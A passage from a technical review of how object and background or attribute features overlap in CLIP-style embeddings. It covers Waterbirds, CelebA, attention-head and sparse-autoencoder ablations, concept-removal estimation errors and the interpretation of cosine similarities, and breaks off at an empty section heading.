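Even an overlap of 0.1 can be harmful if the background has a large effect on the embedding. Suppose bird type shifts an embedding by one unit along c and the background shifts it by three units along s. A classifier that uses c then receives 0.3 units from the background, almost a third as much as from the bird. The background fills most of many photographs, so a ratio like this is plausible.

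It is also unclear whether rendered animals are a good substitute for photographs. Some PUG-Animal images show animals with grass or asphalt textures, which are unlikely to appear in the web captions CLIP was trained on. The grid gives a clean measurement because it breaks up natural combinations, but this also makes its images unlike the ones people use these models on.

### Faces, dogs and clothes

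In *Wring Out the Bias*, Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) argue for rotating embeddings instead of projecting them. They expect that different concepts usually occupy perpendicular subspaces. To support this, they measured the cosines between directions for different concepts on datasets used to study bias, and they report the largest average for each dataset.

| Dataset | Concepts | Largest average cosine | Standard deviation |
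|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | gender, race | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| CelebA | gender, race | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Spawrious | dog breed, background | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| Fashion product images | season, color, gender | 0.231 | 0.222 |

The first three values are very low, and Spawrious is the closest match to Waterbirds because it combines dog breeds with backgrounds. But dogs are an easy case (they were a control in the camel test), so a low cosine for dog breeds is weak evidence that the cosine would also be low for animals with a distinctive habitat.

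The FairFace and CelebA results are probably one measurement, because their averages and standard deviations are identical to four decimal places even though the datasets contain different photographs. This would make sense if the directions came from text prompts, which would be the same for both datasets. CelebA has no race labels, so Gerych and colleagues used CLIP to assign them.

The fashion images are an exception, with an average cosine about nine times as high as on the other datasets. The standard deviation is nearly as large as the average, so some pairs must overlap much more than others. Season, color and gender go together in clothing, so the high average could mean either that the model merges attributes that often occur together, or that it keeps them apart and the estimated directions mix them. If most of the winter clothes in a catalog are dark, the average winter image is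 darker than the average summer image, and the estimated "winter" direction will contain some "dark" even if the embedding keeps the two attributes separate. This mixing can't happen on a complete grid of attribute combinations.

### Linear classifiers that ignore gender

Another way to test separability is to give a classifier training that discourages it from using the spurious feature. In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, the first version of the paper with the camel test, Dai and Joshi (2024) did this with image embeddings from a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14, for 29 CelebA attributes that are unevenly distributed between men and women.

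Dai and Joshi used deep feature reweighting to stop the linear classifier from relying on gender. This method gives rarer combinations of attribute and gender more weight in the loss. It requires gender labels during training and changes only the linear classifier.

More than 25 of the 29 attributes reached a worst-group accuracy above 75%. The best five exceeded 95% in both worst-group and average accuracy. The attributes ranged from subtle ones, such as narrow eyes and straight hair, to obvious ones, such as eyeglasses and hats.

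Compared with an ordinary classifier, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy for blond hair from 47.2% to 89.4%, while average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 90.7%. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.3% to 85.7%, and average accuracy hardly changed (97.8% to 97.5%). Both classifiers used the same embeddings, so the information needed to classify the difficult groups was already there, but the ordinary classifier did not use it.

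This rules out the strongest version of the mixing view, in which class and context can't be separated linearly at all. It doesn't show that the two directions are perpendicular, because a classifier can ignore the spurious feature by using the direction c − κs whenever κ is below 1. Using this direction weakens the class signal. When the direction is rescaled to length one, the class shift along it is √(1 − κ²) times the shift along c.

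Overlap between the two directions can have little effect on accuracy. Suppose each class lies two standard deviations of noise from the boundary along c, and the noise is the same in all directions. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature is then right in every group 98% of the time when κ = 0, 95% when κ = 0.6, and 81% when κ = 0.9, where the two directions are only 26 degrees apart. A worst-group accuracy above 75% is therefore compatible with almost any overlap.

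Linear classifiers can work well even when embeddings are not sums of separate parts. Uselis and colleagues constructed small examples in which linear classifiers classified two concepts without error, though the additive fit was as low as 0.32. This is possible because the embedding of each combination of concepts only has to fall on the correct side of each classifier's boundary.

Low accuracy would be just as hard to interpret. The few attributes with accuracy below 75% might overlap with gender, or they might be hard to see. Narrow eyes, for example, are hard to judge in a small photograph regardless of the embedding's geometry.

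One result on Waterbirds suggests that backgrounds still lower accuracy after reweighting. When Dai and Joshi erased the backgrounds, an ordinary linear classifier reached 91.1% accuracy in the worst group, five points higher than the reweighted classifier with the backgrounds in place. Overlap between class and background features could explain the difference, but so could the extra noise from busy scenes or the limited number of training images of birds on unusual backgrounds.

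Erasing the backgrounds changed CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, and Dai and Joshi conclude from this that its image representations are entangled with spurious features. The zero-shot classifier was built from prompts and kept frozen, so this result doesn't conflict with the finding that a classifier trained on balanced groups can learn to respond mainly to the bird.

### Switching off attention heads

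If class and context come from different parts of the image encoder, we should be able to switch off the parts that handle context. This is fairly easy to try with CLIP's transformer encoders, because their output is a sum of contributions from all the attention heads and a few other components. We can therefore calculate how much each head adds to the score for "waterbird" relative to "landbird".

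*Debiasing CLIP* uses this in a method called Locate-Then-Correct. Using only images of birds on the "wrong" background, the method finds the heads that contribute most to the classification. It then compares the birds that CLIP misclassified with those it classified correctly. Heads that are more prominent in the errors count as spurious, and those more prominent in the correct answers count as class heads. Finally, the simplest version replaces the output of each spurious head with its average over the dataset, so that it no longer varies from image to image.

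The table shows what this ablation alone did to zero-shot accuracy on Waterbirds. The models are open reproductions of CLIP in three sizes.

| Encoder | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% → 62.5% | 72.1% → 75.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.5% → 51.8% | 72.3% → 75.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | 50.3% → 60.5% | 69.5% → 72.1% |

Switching off attention heads raised worst-group accuracy by 7 to 13 points and average accuracy by about 3 points in each model. In ViT-L/14, the method switched off just one head. By contrast, removing the averaged "land" and "water" prompts from image embeddings raised worst-group accuracy by 25 points but lowered average accuracy by 8. Switching off heads helps the worst group less, but it seems to do less damage to the classification of other birds.

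A second step strengthens the class heads along directions taken from text descriptions of the birds. With both steps, worst-group accuracy reached 71% to 75%. For ViT-L/14, most of the improvement came from the second step. As a control, the same paper applied both steps to random heads, which reduced worst-group accuracy to as low as 15%. This confirms that the choice of heads matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ablation, since strengthening random heads could lower accuracy by itself.

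The main weakness is how the method chooses the heads. It uses bird and background labels from 240 mismatched images, so it finds the heads whose removal should help with exactly this problem. The test images are separate, which prevents the most obvious circularity. The method also works for the two larger models when CLIP predicts the background labels itself. With both steps, worst-group accuracy is then 75.5% for ViT-L/14 and 73.7% for ViT-H/14, but for ViT-B/16 it falls from 73.3% to 61.8%.

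As a harder test, *Debiasing CLIP* tries the spurious heads from Waterbirds, combined with the strengthening step, on CounterAnimal, a dataset of photographs of animals in usual and unusual settings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. Accuracy in the unusual settings rose by 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points for the three models. If these heads carried background information in general, the gains would probably be larger. The heads may be specific to birds on land and water, or to images made by pasting one photograph onto another.

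Based on further experiments, the paper suggests that the spurious heads encode the association between bird and background rather than the background itself. When the task was to classify the background instead of the bird, the method picked out a different head. Switching off that head greatly reduced accuracy on backgrounds, while switching off the original heads had a much smaller effect. The original heads also mattered little when the prompts named both the bird and the background, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean".

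This is evidence for both sides. If some heads encode the association and others encode the bird or the background, the model has mixed class and context during training, as the opposing view holds. But it has mixed them in a few heads, which can be switched off while keeping the rest. The pattern also seems to depend on the attribute. In a dataset of occupations, the same heads encoded both gender and the association with gender. The paper leaves out CelebA because, it says, zero-shot CLIP shows no significant gender bias on that dataset.

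Features handled by separate heads also may not have perpendicular directions in the final embedding. One head could add a "water" vector and another a "waterbird" vector that points in a similar direction. Ablating the first head would leave the "waterbird" vector intact, but projecting "water" out of the final embedding would damage both vectors. The ablations therefore show that some of the unwanted influence can be separated inside the encoder, before the heads' contributions are added.

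### Switching off sparse-autoencoder features

A single attention head may handle several concepts. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, breaks a model's internal activations into finer parts. It learns to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and many of these vectors, called features, correspond to recognizable things. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, with 49,152 features for 768-dimensional activations.

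To remove the background in Waterbirds, they found features that were more active on images with a water background than on other images. They set those features to zero and measured the effect on zero-shot classification. On CelebA they reversed the usual task, classifying gender and removing the features for blond hair. In both cases, they chose the feature-selection threshold that gave the best combination of overall and worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

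On Waterbirds, ablation at the best layer raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6% and overall accuracy from 68.8% to 72.0%. On CelebA, ablation at the best layer raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1% and overall accuracy from 92.8% to 93.6%. One would expect these gains if the ablation removed context without damaging class information.

These gains are very small, though. On Waterbirds, the improvement is 14 more correct answers in the worst group. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images, in which case the improvement is six images. Joseph and colleagues also report the best autoencoder for each of 12 layers, and picking the best of many results tends to exaggerate a small effect. In seven of the 12 layers, the ablation didn't change worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

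Joseph and colleagues also applied the same selection procedure to the model's individual neurons. This never changed accuracy on Waterbirds, and on CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by about one point at most. The dictionary features thus separate the attributes better than single neurons do. This gives the separability view only limited support, because directions can be perpendicular without lining up with any neuron.

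Joseph and colleagues suggest that widespread features such as backgrounds are easiest to separate in early layers, before the network mixes them with other features. The best layer for Waterbirds was an early one (layer 2, counting from zero), while the best layers for hair color were 7 and 8. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because the results differed by just a few images between layers.

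Worst-group accuracy rose much more, to 36.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, when the selection rule allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%. So only about two of the 14 points gained on Waterbirds came from features that could be removed without lowering accuracy in the other groups. Losses in those groups could mean that the removed features also contained class information. But accuracy for waterbirds on water could fall even if the ablation removed only the background, because the water helps identify them.

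## The case that the overlap comes from how directions are estimated

Uselis and colleagues measured small cosines on datasets where every animal appears on every background. People who want to remove a background rarely have such a dataset, and more often estimate the background direction from photographs in which most waterbirds are on water. On the third view, much of the reported overlap comes from this estimation, even if c and s are perpendicular in the model.

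### Contamination equals the label correlation

Let y be the class label (+1 for waterbird, −1 for landbird) and a the background label (+1 for water, −1 for land), with both values of each label equally common. Suppose an image embedding is

x = y·c + a·s + noise

where c and s are perpendicular, have length one, and the noise averages to zero in every group.

Now average the embeddings of all the water images. Each contributes one unit of s. Each also contributes +c or −c, depending on the bird. If 95% of the water images show waterbirds, the average of y among them is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which is the label correlation ρ. The water images therefore average s + ρc, the land images average −s − ρc, and the difference of means is

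2(s + ρc)

So the contamination α equals ρ. In this idealized version of Waterbirds, the estimated background direction has a cosine of 0.67 with the bird direction, although the true overlap κ is zero. Collecting more images with the same skew doesn't remove this estimated overlap, because it reduces only the noise.

Estimating the class direction in the same way gives c + ρs, which includes part of the spurious direction. The cosine between the two estimates is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²), which rises quickly even for modest correlations.

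| Label correlation ρ | Cosine of estimated s with true c | Cosine between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

At ρ = 0.9, the estimated directions for bird and background are only 6 degrees apart, in a model where the true directions are at right angles.

The real Waterbirds training set has far more landbirds than waterbirds, so α becomes the share of waterbirds among water images minus their share among land images. This is 0.852 − 0.016, or about 0.84, if the bird and the background shift the embedding equally far. If the background shifts it three times as far as the bird does, α falls to about 0.28, and if the background shifts it less than the bird does, α is larger than 0.84.

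Balancing the groups removes the effect. If half of the water images and half of the land images show waterbirds, y averages zero on both sides and the difference of means is exactly 2s. This doesn't require discarding images, because one can average each of the four groups separately and weight the four averages equally. Doing so adds noise, mostly from the 56 images of waterbirds on land. But if the noise along c is as large as the bird's own shift, the random error in α is only about 0.04, compared with a systematic error of 0.84 without balancing. An even simpler fix is to hold the class constant and subtract the average landbird on land from the average landbird on water.

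But the contaminated direction is the correct one to remove if the aim is linear guardedness on the skewed data. Methods that guarantee linear guardedness, such as those that *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) compares, remove the covariance between embedding and label. For a yes-or-no label, that covariance points along the difference of means, which here is s + ρc. So α = ρ is an error only if the aim is to remove what the water looks like and nothing else.

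### Trained classifiers can use the bird too

Trained classifiers have the same problem, as Holstege and colleagues argue, because a duck suggests water when the background is blurred or mostly hidden. In the simple model above, the size of the effect can be calculated for a classifier fitted by least squares. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, its weights have

α = ρσ² / (σ² + 1 − ρ²)

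With ρ = 0.9, the trained classifier has α = 0.16 for σ = 0.2, 0.51 for σ = 0.5 and 0.76 for σ = 1. It relies less on the bird when the background is clearer. Under these assumptions, it is always less contaminated than the difference of means, which has α = 0.9 at any noise level. Pahde and colleagues' finding that mean differences align better with the true direction may therefore not hold when labels are strongly correlated.

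Contamination can persist even when the background alone is enough to predict the label, contrary to what the formula suggests. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* under the most favorable conditions, where the embedding stores the task and the unwanted concept in separate coordinates and the concept's coordinates separate its labels perfectly. A maximum-margin classifier for the concept still uses the task coordinates if they also separate the concept labels among the examples closest to the boundary.

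Four images show how a classifier trained to predict the background can also come to use the bird. Each image is a pair of coordinates, background first and bird second. A waterbird on faint water is at (1, 1), a landbird on faint land is at (−1, −1), a landbird on obvious water is at (3, −1), and a waterbird on obvious land is at (−3, 1). A classifier that uses only the background gets all four right with a margin of 1. One that weights bird and background equally also gets all four right, but with a margin of 1.41, so training that maximizes the margin selects it over the first. Using the bird raises the margin on the two faint backgrounds, where the bird agrees with the label, and lowers it from 3 to 1.41 on the two obvious ones.

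The four groups in this example are balanced and ρ is zero. The difference of means contains only background, yet the widest-margin classifier has α = 1. Equal group sizes therefore do not fully protect trained classifiers, because the skew that matters is among the hard examples. To get a clean classifier, Kumar and colleagues train it on data in which the class takes only one value.

They then tested how using such classifiers for concept removal affects a model. They used iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier for the unwanted concept, projects out its weight vector, and repeats the process on what remains. The text embeddings came from the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned for each task, and, for a synthetic dataset, from sums of GloVe word vectors.

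Kumar and colleagues started each test with a frozen task classifier that they had trained to ignore the unwanted concept, so a correct removal should have left its accuracy unchanged. In one test, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". After the removal, accuracy dropped to chance for every label correlation they tried except zero. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the unwanted concept, accuracy fell below 60% when the labels were correlated.

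On the synthetic data, accuracy fell to chance even when the labels were uncorrelated, though it fell faster when they were correlated. Part of the damage must therefore come from repeated projection, which removes another direction at each step. Stopping early wasn't safe either. At a label correlation of 0.6, by the time task accuracy began to drop, changing the unwanted concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than it did before removal began.

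These experiments are a strong reason for caution about repeated projection with trained classifiers, but they are weaker evidence about CLIP, where methods usually remove a few directions once. Fine-tuning RoBERTa may also have mixed task and concept in the embeddings themselves, in which case the classifiers weren't the only cause.

### Changing the sample but not the model

A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and changes only the data used to examine it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher et al., 2026) did this with VGG-16, an older image network, trained to classify skin lesions. The study pasted an artifact that looks like the edge of a microscope lens into some of the examination images. This artifact did not appear in the training data.

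Rane and colleagues raised the correlation between melanoma and the artifact from 0.30 to 0.94 across nine samples. As the correlation rose, so did the artifact's importance as estimated by a linear classifier trained on the model's last layers, reaching as much as 12% of the total for all classes and artifacts. The model was the same throughout, so only the sample can explain the rise. Their proposed method, which accounts for the other concepts and the class when it scores each concept, gave the artifact less than 1%.

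Scores based on concept activation vectors, however, stayed high and fluctuated as the correlation rose. Under the simple model they would have increased steadily, so they must have other problems as well. Another limitation is that the experiment measured importance scores, not angles between directions.

An experiment by Nicolson and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse the two explanations. They trained three networks, each on a different dataset of simple shapes. In the first dataset, every combination of color, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The cosine between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" was not positive in the first network, slightly positive in the second, and almost as high in the third as the cosine between two vectors for the same concept.

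Nicolson and colleagues attribute the trend to the growing association between the two concepts. But from one network to the next, that association changed in the data used to fit the vectors, and the training data changed too, so the trend could come from either the model or the estimation. In the third dataset, no estimation method could have separated the concepts, because there were no red squares or blue triangles.

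They also found negative cosines between colors and suggested that the model encodes "red" partly as "not blue". The estimation method can also produce negative cosines. If three equally common colors have perpendicular embeddings, and each color's vector is its average minus the average of the other two, the cosine between any two of these vectors is −0.5.

### Concept vectors for CelebA

Erogullari and colleagues compare a table of correlations between the labels of the 40 CelebA attributes with a table of cosines between separately fitted concept vectors for those attributes. The same two blocks appear in both tables, one of attributes more common among women, such as lipstick and earrings, and one of attributes more common among men, such as goatees and neckties.

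The study did not test CLIP. The vectors for the two tables came from VGG16, and further tests used ResNet18 and a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes an image and can generate an edited version of it. The baseline vectors were differences of means, so by the algebra above, each should contain every other attribute in proportion to its correlation with the target attribute. If two attributes have a label correlation of only 0.3, and no others are involved, their vectors should have a cosine of 0.55 even if the model represents the attributes in perpendicular directions.

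The third view therefore predicts the matching blocks, but so does the first. Erogullari and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet18 on CelebA itself to recognize blond hair, and a network trained on correlated attributes may well merge them.

They then refitted all 40 vectors together, adding a penalty that grows with the squared cosine between each pair. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were perpendicular or nearly so. On average, the vectors' ability to rank images with an attribute above images without it rose at first, then settled slightly below where it started. "Pale skin" gained the most and "young" lost the most. When the penalty's weight was very large, the ranking ability collapsed.

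The penalty would produce right angles whether or not the attributes were perpendicular in the network, so this result does not show that they were. With hundreds of dimensions and only 40 attributes, perpendicular vectors can still carry information about each attribute. If smiling really does share a direction with high cheekbones in the network, the penalty makes at least one of the two vectors less accurate by forcing them apart.

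A removal test by Erogullari and colleagues is more informative because they controlled the correlations. They trained VGG16 on CelebA images after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. About 15% of CelebA images show blond hair, so roughly 93% of the images with a timestamp were blond, compared with 10% of the other images. By the formula for unequal classes, the baseline timestamp vector should contain about 0.84 units of "blond" and 0.4 units of "box" per unit of "timestamp", if all three shift the embedding equally.

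The results fit this prediction. Subtracting the baseline vector improved accuracy only slightly on test images with timestamps and considerably reduced it on clean images. With the perpendicular vector, the network did well on both. At least for this pair, the same network contained a less contaminated direction, so its representation of hair and timestamps didn't make the damage unavoidable. The evidence from the diffusion autoencoder consists of example pictures, in which adding the baseline "necktie" vector to a face also added a mustache and eyeglasses, while adding the perpendicular one did not.

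### Text prompts inherit the correlations in captions

Getting a direction from prompts involves no fitting, so there is no sample to balance. But the text encoder learned from pretraining captions, which have their own correlations. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the camel-and-desert argument to landbirds and land. Its theorem assumes the two are associated and derives the consequences, so it isn't evidence that the association exists.

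A result on a different topic makes the link to estimation precise. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, ask why text embeddings reflect hierarchies such as animal, dog and labrador. They analyze a simplified model in which the image embeddings are fixed and each caption has its own freely adjustable vector. For a linear version of the contrastive loss, the best vector for a caption is a positive multiple of

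(average of the images with that caption) − ξ × (average of all images)

where ξ is a number that depends on how common the caption is, and is close to 1 if all captions are equally common. For two equally common captions, subtracting one vector from the other cancels the overall average and leaves a difference of means. In this model, a contrast between prompts is the same estimate as before, computed on the pretraining data.

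Nguyen and colleagues derive the same form for CLIP's own loss only when a penalty on the length of the text vectors is very strong. This condition resembles the start of training, but the context in a caption's vector can shrink later, as in the camel calculation. The difference of means is therefore better read as a tendency than an exact formula for CLIP's prompts.

This explanation does predict an asymmetry that does not appear in the balanced Waterbirds calculation. Suppose 80% of photographs captioned "waterbird" show water, compared with 10% of those captioned "landbird". The class contrast then contains 0.7 units of background per unit of bird. The background contrast contains much less bird, because most photographs of lakes have no bird in them. If 3% of lake photographs show a waterbird and 0.5% a landbird, while 0.5% of forest photographs show a waterbird and 2% a landbird, the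 background contrast contains only 0.02 units of bird per unit of background.

On these made-up but plausible figures, the class prompts are heavily contaminated and the background prompts hardly at all. Prompts for parts of objects would be contaminated too, because nearly every photograph captioned "beak" shows a bird. This may be why prompts for parts mostly measured the class in Kazmierczak and colleagues' experiment, and it is a reason not to assume that "water background" does too.

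*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that captions have this effect on real CLIP models. LAION-400M is a public collection of image-caption pairs used to train open versions of CLIP. Girrbach and colleagues used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of people in the images. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", they took the images whose captions mentioned the category and that showed only women or only men, and computed the share that showed women. They also measured how much closer the category's text embedding was to images of women than to images of men.

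If a text embedding follows the average of its images, the second quantity should rise in a straight line with the first. It roughly did, with a correlation between 0.75 and 0.84 depending on the comparison images. A straight line explained 57% to 71% of the variance. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

This evidence is observational, and any categories that are gendered by definition would fit the line without being biased. The unexplained part could come from indirect associations between words, or from training itself. The result also concerns gender rather than backgrounds. Still, it covers thousands of concepts, and the simple averaging account predicts both its direction and its shape.

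Co-occurrence in captions also affects accuracy. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell by up to 10% when the image had a small picture pasted into it of an object that rarely appears with the main object in captions.

### Estimation error or property of the model?

When directions are fitted to labelled images, it is fairly clear that the overlap comes from estimation error. Two people with differently skewed samples get different directions from the same model, and balancing the sample changes the direction without changing the model.

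It is harder to say whether overlap between directions taken from prompts is an estimation error. Uselis and colleagues treat prompts as linear classifiers applied to image embeddings. If that is all they are, then c and s belong to the image embeddings, and "waterbird" minus "landbird" is an estimate of c that pretraining computed from skewed captions. But this estimate is also stored in the model's weights, and users can't rebalance the web data used to train it. Someone with balanced images can therefore avoid the contamination, while someone using a frozen classifier built from prompts can't.

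The first and third views differ about the image encoder. If the first is right, a direction estimated from perfectly balanced photographs would still overlap with the class, whereas if the third is right, the overlap would nearly vanish. The grid measurements support the third view on average, though not necessarily for pairs such as camels and deserts.

An estimation error in the text encoder (the third view) could also create a true overlap in the image encoder (the first view), because CLIP trains the two together. If skewed data moves the embedding of the caption "desert" towards camels, training then pulls photographs of empty deserts towards that caption, and so towards camels. Nguyen and colleagues hold the images fixed in their main analysis and examine only a single update of the image embeddings, so their results don't establish how much overlap arises this way.

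The attention heads in *Debiasing CLIP* suggest that how directions are estimated may explain part of the overlap. A contaminated class prompt would explain why a head that encodes water affects the score for "waterbird", but not why some heads seem to encode the association between bird and background.

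## How overlap is measured, and why measurements disagree

Published cosine similarities between a class and its background in CLIP-style models range from about 0.02, for dog breeds on various backgrounds, to 0.75, for a landbird prompt and a land prompt. The models themselves probably differ much less, because researchers compute these cosines from different kinds of vectors. Several measures also depend on things other than overlap, such as the number of dimensions or how skewed the dataset is.

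### Single prompts and contrast directions

Chuang and colleagues compared each class prompt with prompts for the spurious attributes. For Waterbirds, for example, they compared "This is a picture of a landbird" with "This is a land background".

| Class prompt | Cosine with one attribute | Cosine with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 0.75 (land) | 0.66 (water) |
| Waterbird | 0.65 (land) | 0.70 (water) |
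| Dark hair | 0.83 (male) | 0.78 (female) |
| Blond hair | 0.77 (male) | 0.85 (female) |

They conclude that the class prompts lean towards particular attributes. The differences between entries support this, but the size of each entry mostly reflects a component that all the prompts share. Two unit-length embeddings that share a component with a squared length of 0.65 and are otherwise perpendicular have a cosine of 0.65, which is the value for "waterbird" and "land".

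Contrast directions cancel the common component. If t₁ and t₀ are the landbird and waterbird prompts, and b₁ and b₀ are the land and water prompts, the cosine of the two contrasts is

(t₁ − t₀) · (b₁ − b₀) / (‖t₁ − t₀‖ ‖b₁ − b₀‖)

The table gives the numerator: (0.75 − 0.66) − (0.65 − 0.70) = 0.14. Each length in the denominator is √(2 − 2q), where q is the cosine between the two prompts in that pair. The table doesn't include q, so we have to assume values for it. If q is 0.85 for the birds and 0.80 for the backgrounds, the lengths are about 0.55 and 0.63, and the contrast cosine is about 0.40.

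The result depends heavily on these assumed values. It would be 0.23 if both were 0.70, and 0.70 if both were 0.90. Rounding in the table matters less, since the 0.40 would still be between 0.35 and 0.46.

For CelebA, the numerator is (0.83 − 0.78) − (0.77 − 0.85) = 0.13, and the same assumed lengths give a cosine of about 0.38. A separate test by Chuang and colleagues gives some support for a q of 0.85 for the gender pair. Prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" were 0.54 to 0.56 apart on average, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.85 if the embeddings have length one.

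Some of the Waterbirds overlap may come from the wording, because "landbird" contains "land" and "waterbird" contains "water". Prompts such as "sparrow" and "gull" would avoid this. The hair and gender prompts share no such words but give a similar cosine, so wording is unlikely to explain all of the overlap.

### The chance level

Unrelated directions rarely have a cosine of exactly zero. In d dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.044 for 512 dimensions and 0.036 for 768. A cosine of 0.025 therefore can't be distinguished from zero. This applies to three of the four averages that Gerych and colleagues reported. The 0.40 above is about nine standard deviations from zero.

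This baseline assumes that embeddings vary equally in all directions, but they don't. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek, 2026) measured how much image and text embeddings vary along each direction. In CLIP ViT-L/14, 164 of the 768 directions each had less than about a fifth of the average variance. Removing them lowered top-5 accuracy on ImageNet only from 91.2% to 91.1%, whereas removing 164 random directions lowered it to 89.3%. In the largest SigLIP 2 model tested, 405 of 1,024 directions were of this kind.

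Leaving out the 164 directions raises the chance level only from 0.036 to 0.041. A few directions with very large variance would matter more. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the differences between random groups of images have a typical cosine of about

√(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ

If half of the variance in a 512-dimensional embedding is spread evenly over 20 directions and the other half over the remaining 492, the typical chance cosine is 0.11 instead of 0.044. In that case, the averages of 0.09 to 0.12 that Uselis and colleagues measured on complete grids would be no higher than chance. The baseline is therefore better estimated from the data, by shuffling the attribute labels many times and recomputing the direction each time.

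### Why text and images give different answers

Cosines between two prompts, between two images, and between a prompt and an image are on different scales. The prompts above have cosines of 0.65 to 0.85 with each other, while the colour prompts that Adila and colleagues tested had cosines of only about 0.24 with matching images. This is because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space. Researchers call this separation the modality gap and usually measure it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding.

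*Hide and Seek* (2026) models an embedding as the center of the text or image region plus an offset for the concept. The text embedding of "dog" is μ_text + v_dog, and the embedding of a dog picture is μ_img + v_dog. A direct comparison of the two reflects the distance between the centers as well as the concept. Subtracting one text embedding from another, or one average image embedding from another, cancels the center. If the model were exact, these text and image contrasts would be identical for the same concept.

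They differ partly because the two regions also have different shapes. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) adjusts each dimension's standard deviation as well as its average when converting between SigLIP 2 text and image embeddings, because otherwise the ranges don't match. If a concept points along (1, 1) in the text embeddings, and the image embeddings stretch the first axis threefold, the concept points along (3, 1) there, 27 degrees away from its direction in the text embeddings.

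The two estimates may also refer to different things, since "land" is broader than the forests in Waterbirds, and an image estimate from a skewed sample includes some of the bird feature. Moving the text and image regions closer together solves neither problem. It can also change the order of the class scores and lower accuracy (*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, 2026).

So a text overlap of 0.40 for birds and backgrounds is compatible with an image overlap of 0.1 on the grids. The 0.40 also comes from one pair that researchers chose because it causes errors, while the 0.1 is an average over thousands of pairs.

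Comparing a prompt with parts of an image can mislead when the parts are labeled by their similarity to the prompt. To decide which group of patches is the object, Zawish and Davy choose the group less similar to the prompt on datasets with a spurious background, and the more similar group on CelebA. They report that background patches match a bird prompt better than the bird does. They find the same pattern on UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars in which the background and an added object both correlate with the class, but not on CelebA. Their rule would produce this pattern whatever the model had learned, so the pattern is not evidence that CLIP mixes birds with backgrounds. A fair test would use the actual outlines of the birds, which were needed to cut them out for Waterbirds.

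### Similarity between whole images

Another approach is to change one thing in the image and see how far the embedding moves. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) did this for UrbanCars with a frozen CLIP model. Pairs of images with the same class and background had a mean cosine similarity of 0.630. It fell to 0.589 when only the background differed, and to 0.584 when only the class differed.

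The squared distance between two group averages is twice the drop in the mean cosine, so changing the background moves the average embedding by about 0.29 and changing the class moves it by about 0.30. These numbers are compatible with any angle between the two shifts.

Finding the angle between the class and background shifts requires pairs that differ in both class and background. If the shifts point in similar directions, a city car in a city and a country car in the countryside will be especially far apart. A city car in the countryside and a country car in a city will be closer together, because the two shifts partly cancel. If the shifts are additive, the difference in mean cosine between these two kinds of pair equals the dot product of the shifts. With the lengths above, an overlap of 0.3 would produce a difference of only 0.026.

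Mertia and colleagues also looked at pairs of training images from different classes. Only 18.1% of all such pairs shared a background or an added object, but 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs did. They use high similarity to find biased pairs without attribute labels, which seems sensible. Similarity has the same limitation as a measure of overlap, because two images with the same background are more similar even if the background direction is perpendicular to the class direction.

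The raw cosine similarity between two image embeddings reflects everything in the images. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, found that the similarities of same-class pairs overlap with those of different-class pairs about as much in SigLIP 2 as in SigLIP, even though SigLIP 2's training also compares images with images. They recommend measuring similarity along directions relevant to the task.

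The harm an overlap can do also depends on how often the two features occur together and how strong they are. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) multiply the cosine by both quantities. They tested this mainly on sparse autoencoders for a small language model, but the reasoning also applies to images. With equally strong features, a cosine of 0.5 between features that occur together in 1% of images contributes 0.005, while a cosine of 0.1 between features that occur together in 90% contributes 0.09. Nearly every photograph of a bird has a background, so even a small overlap between bird and background features can matter.

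### Principal angles between subspaces

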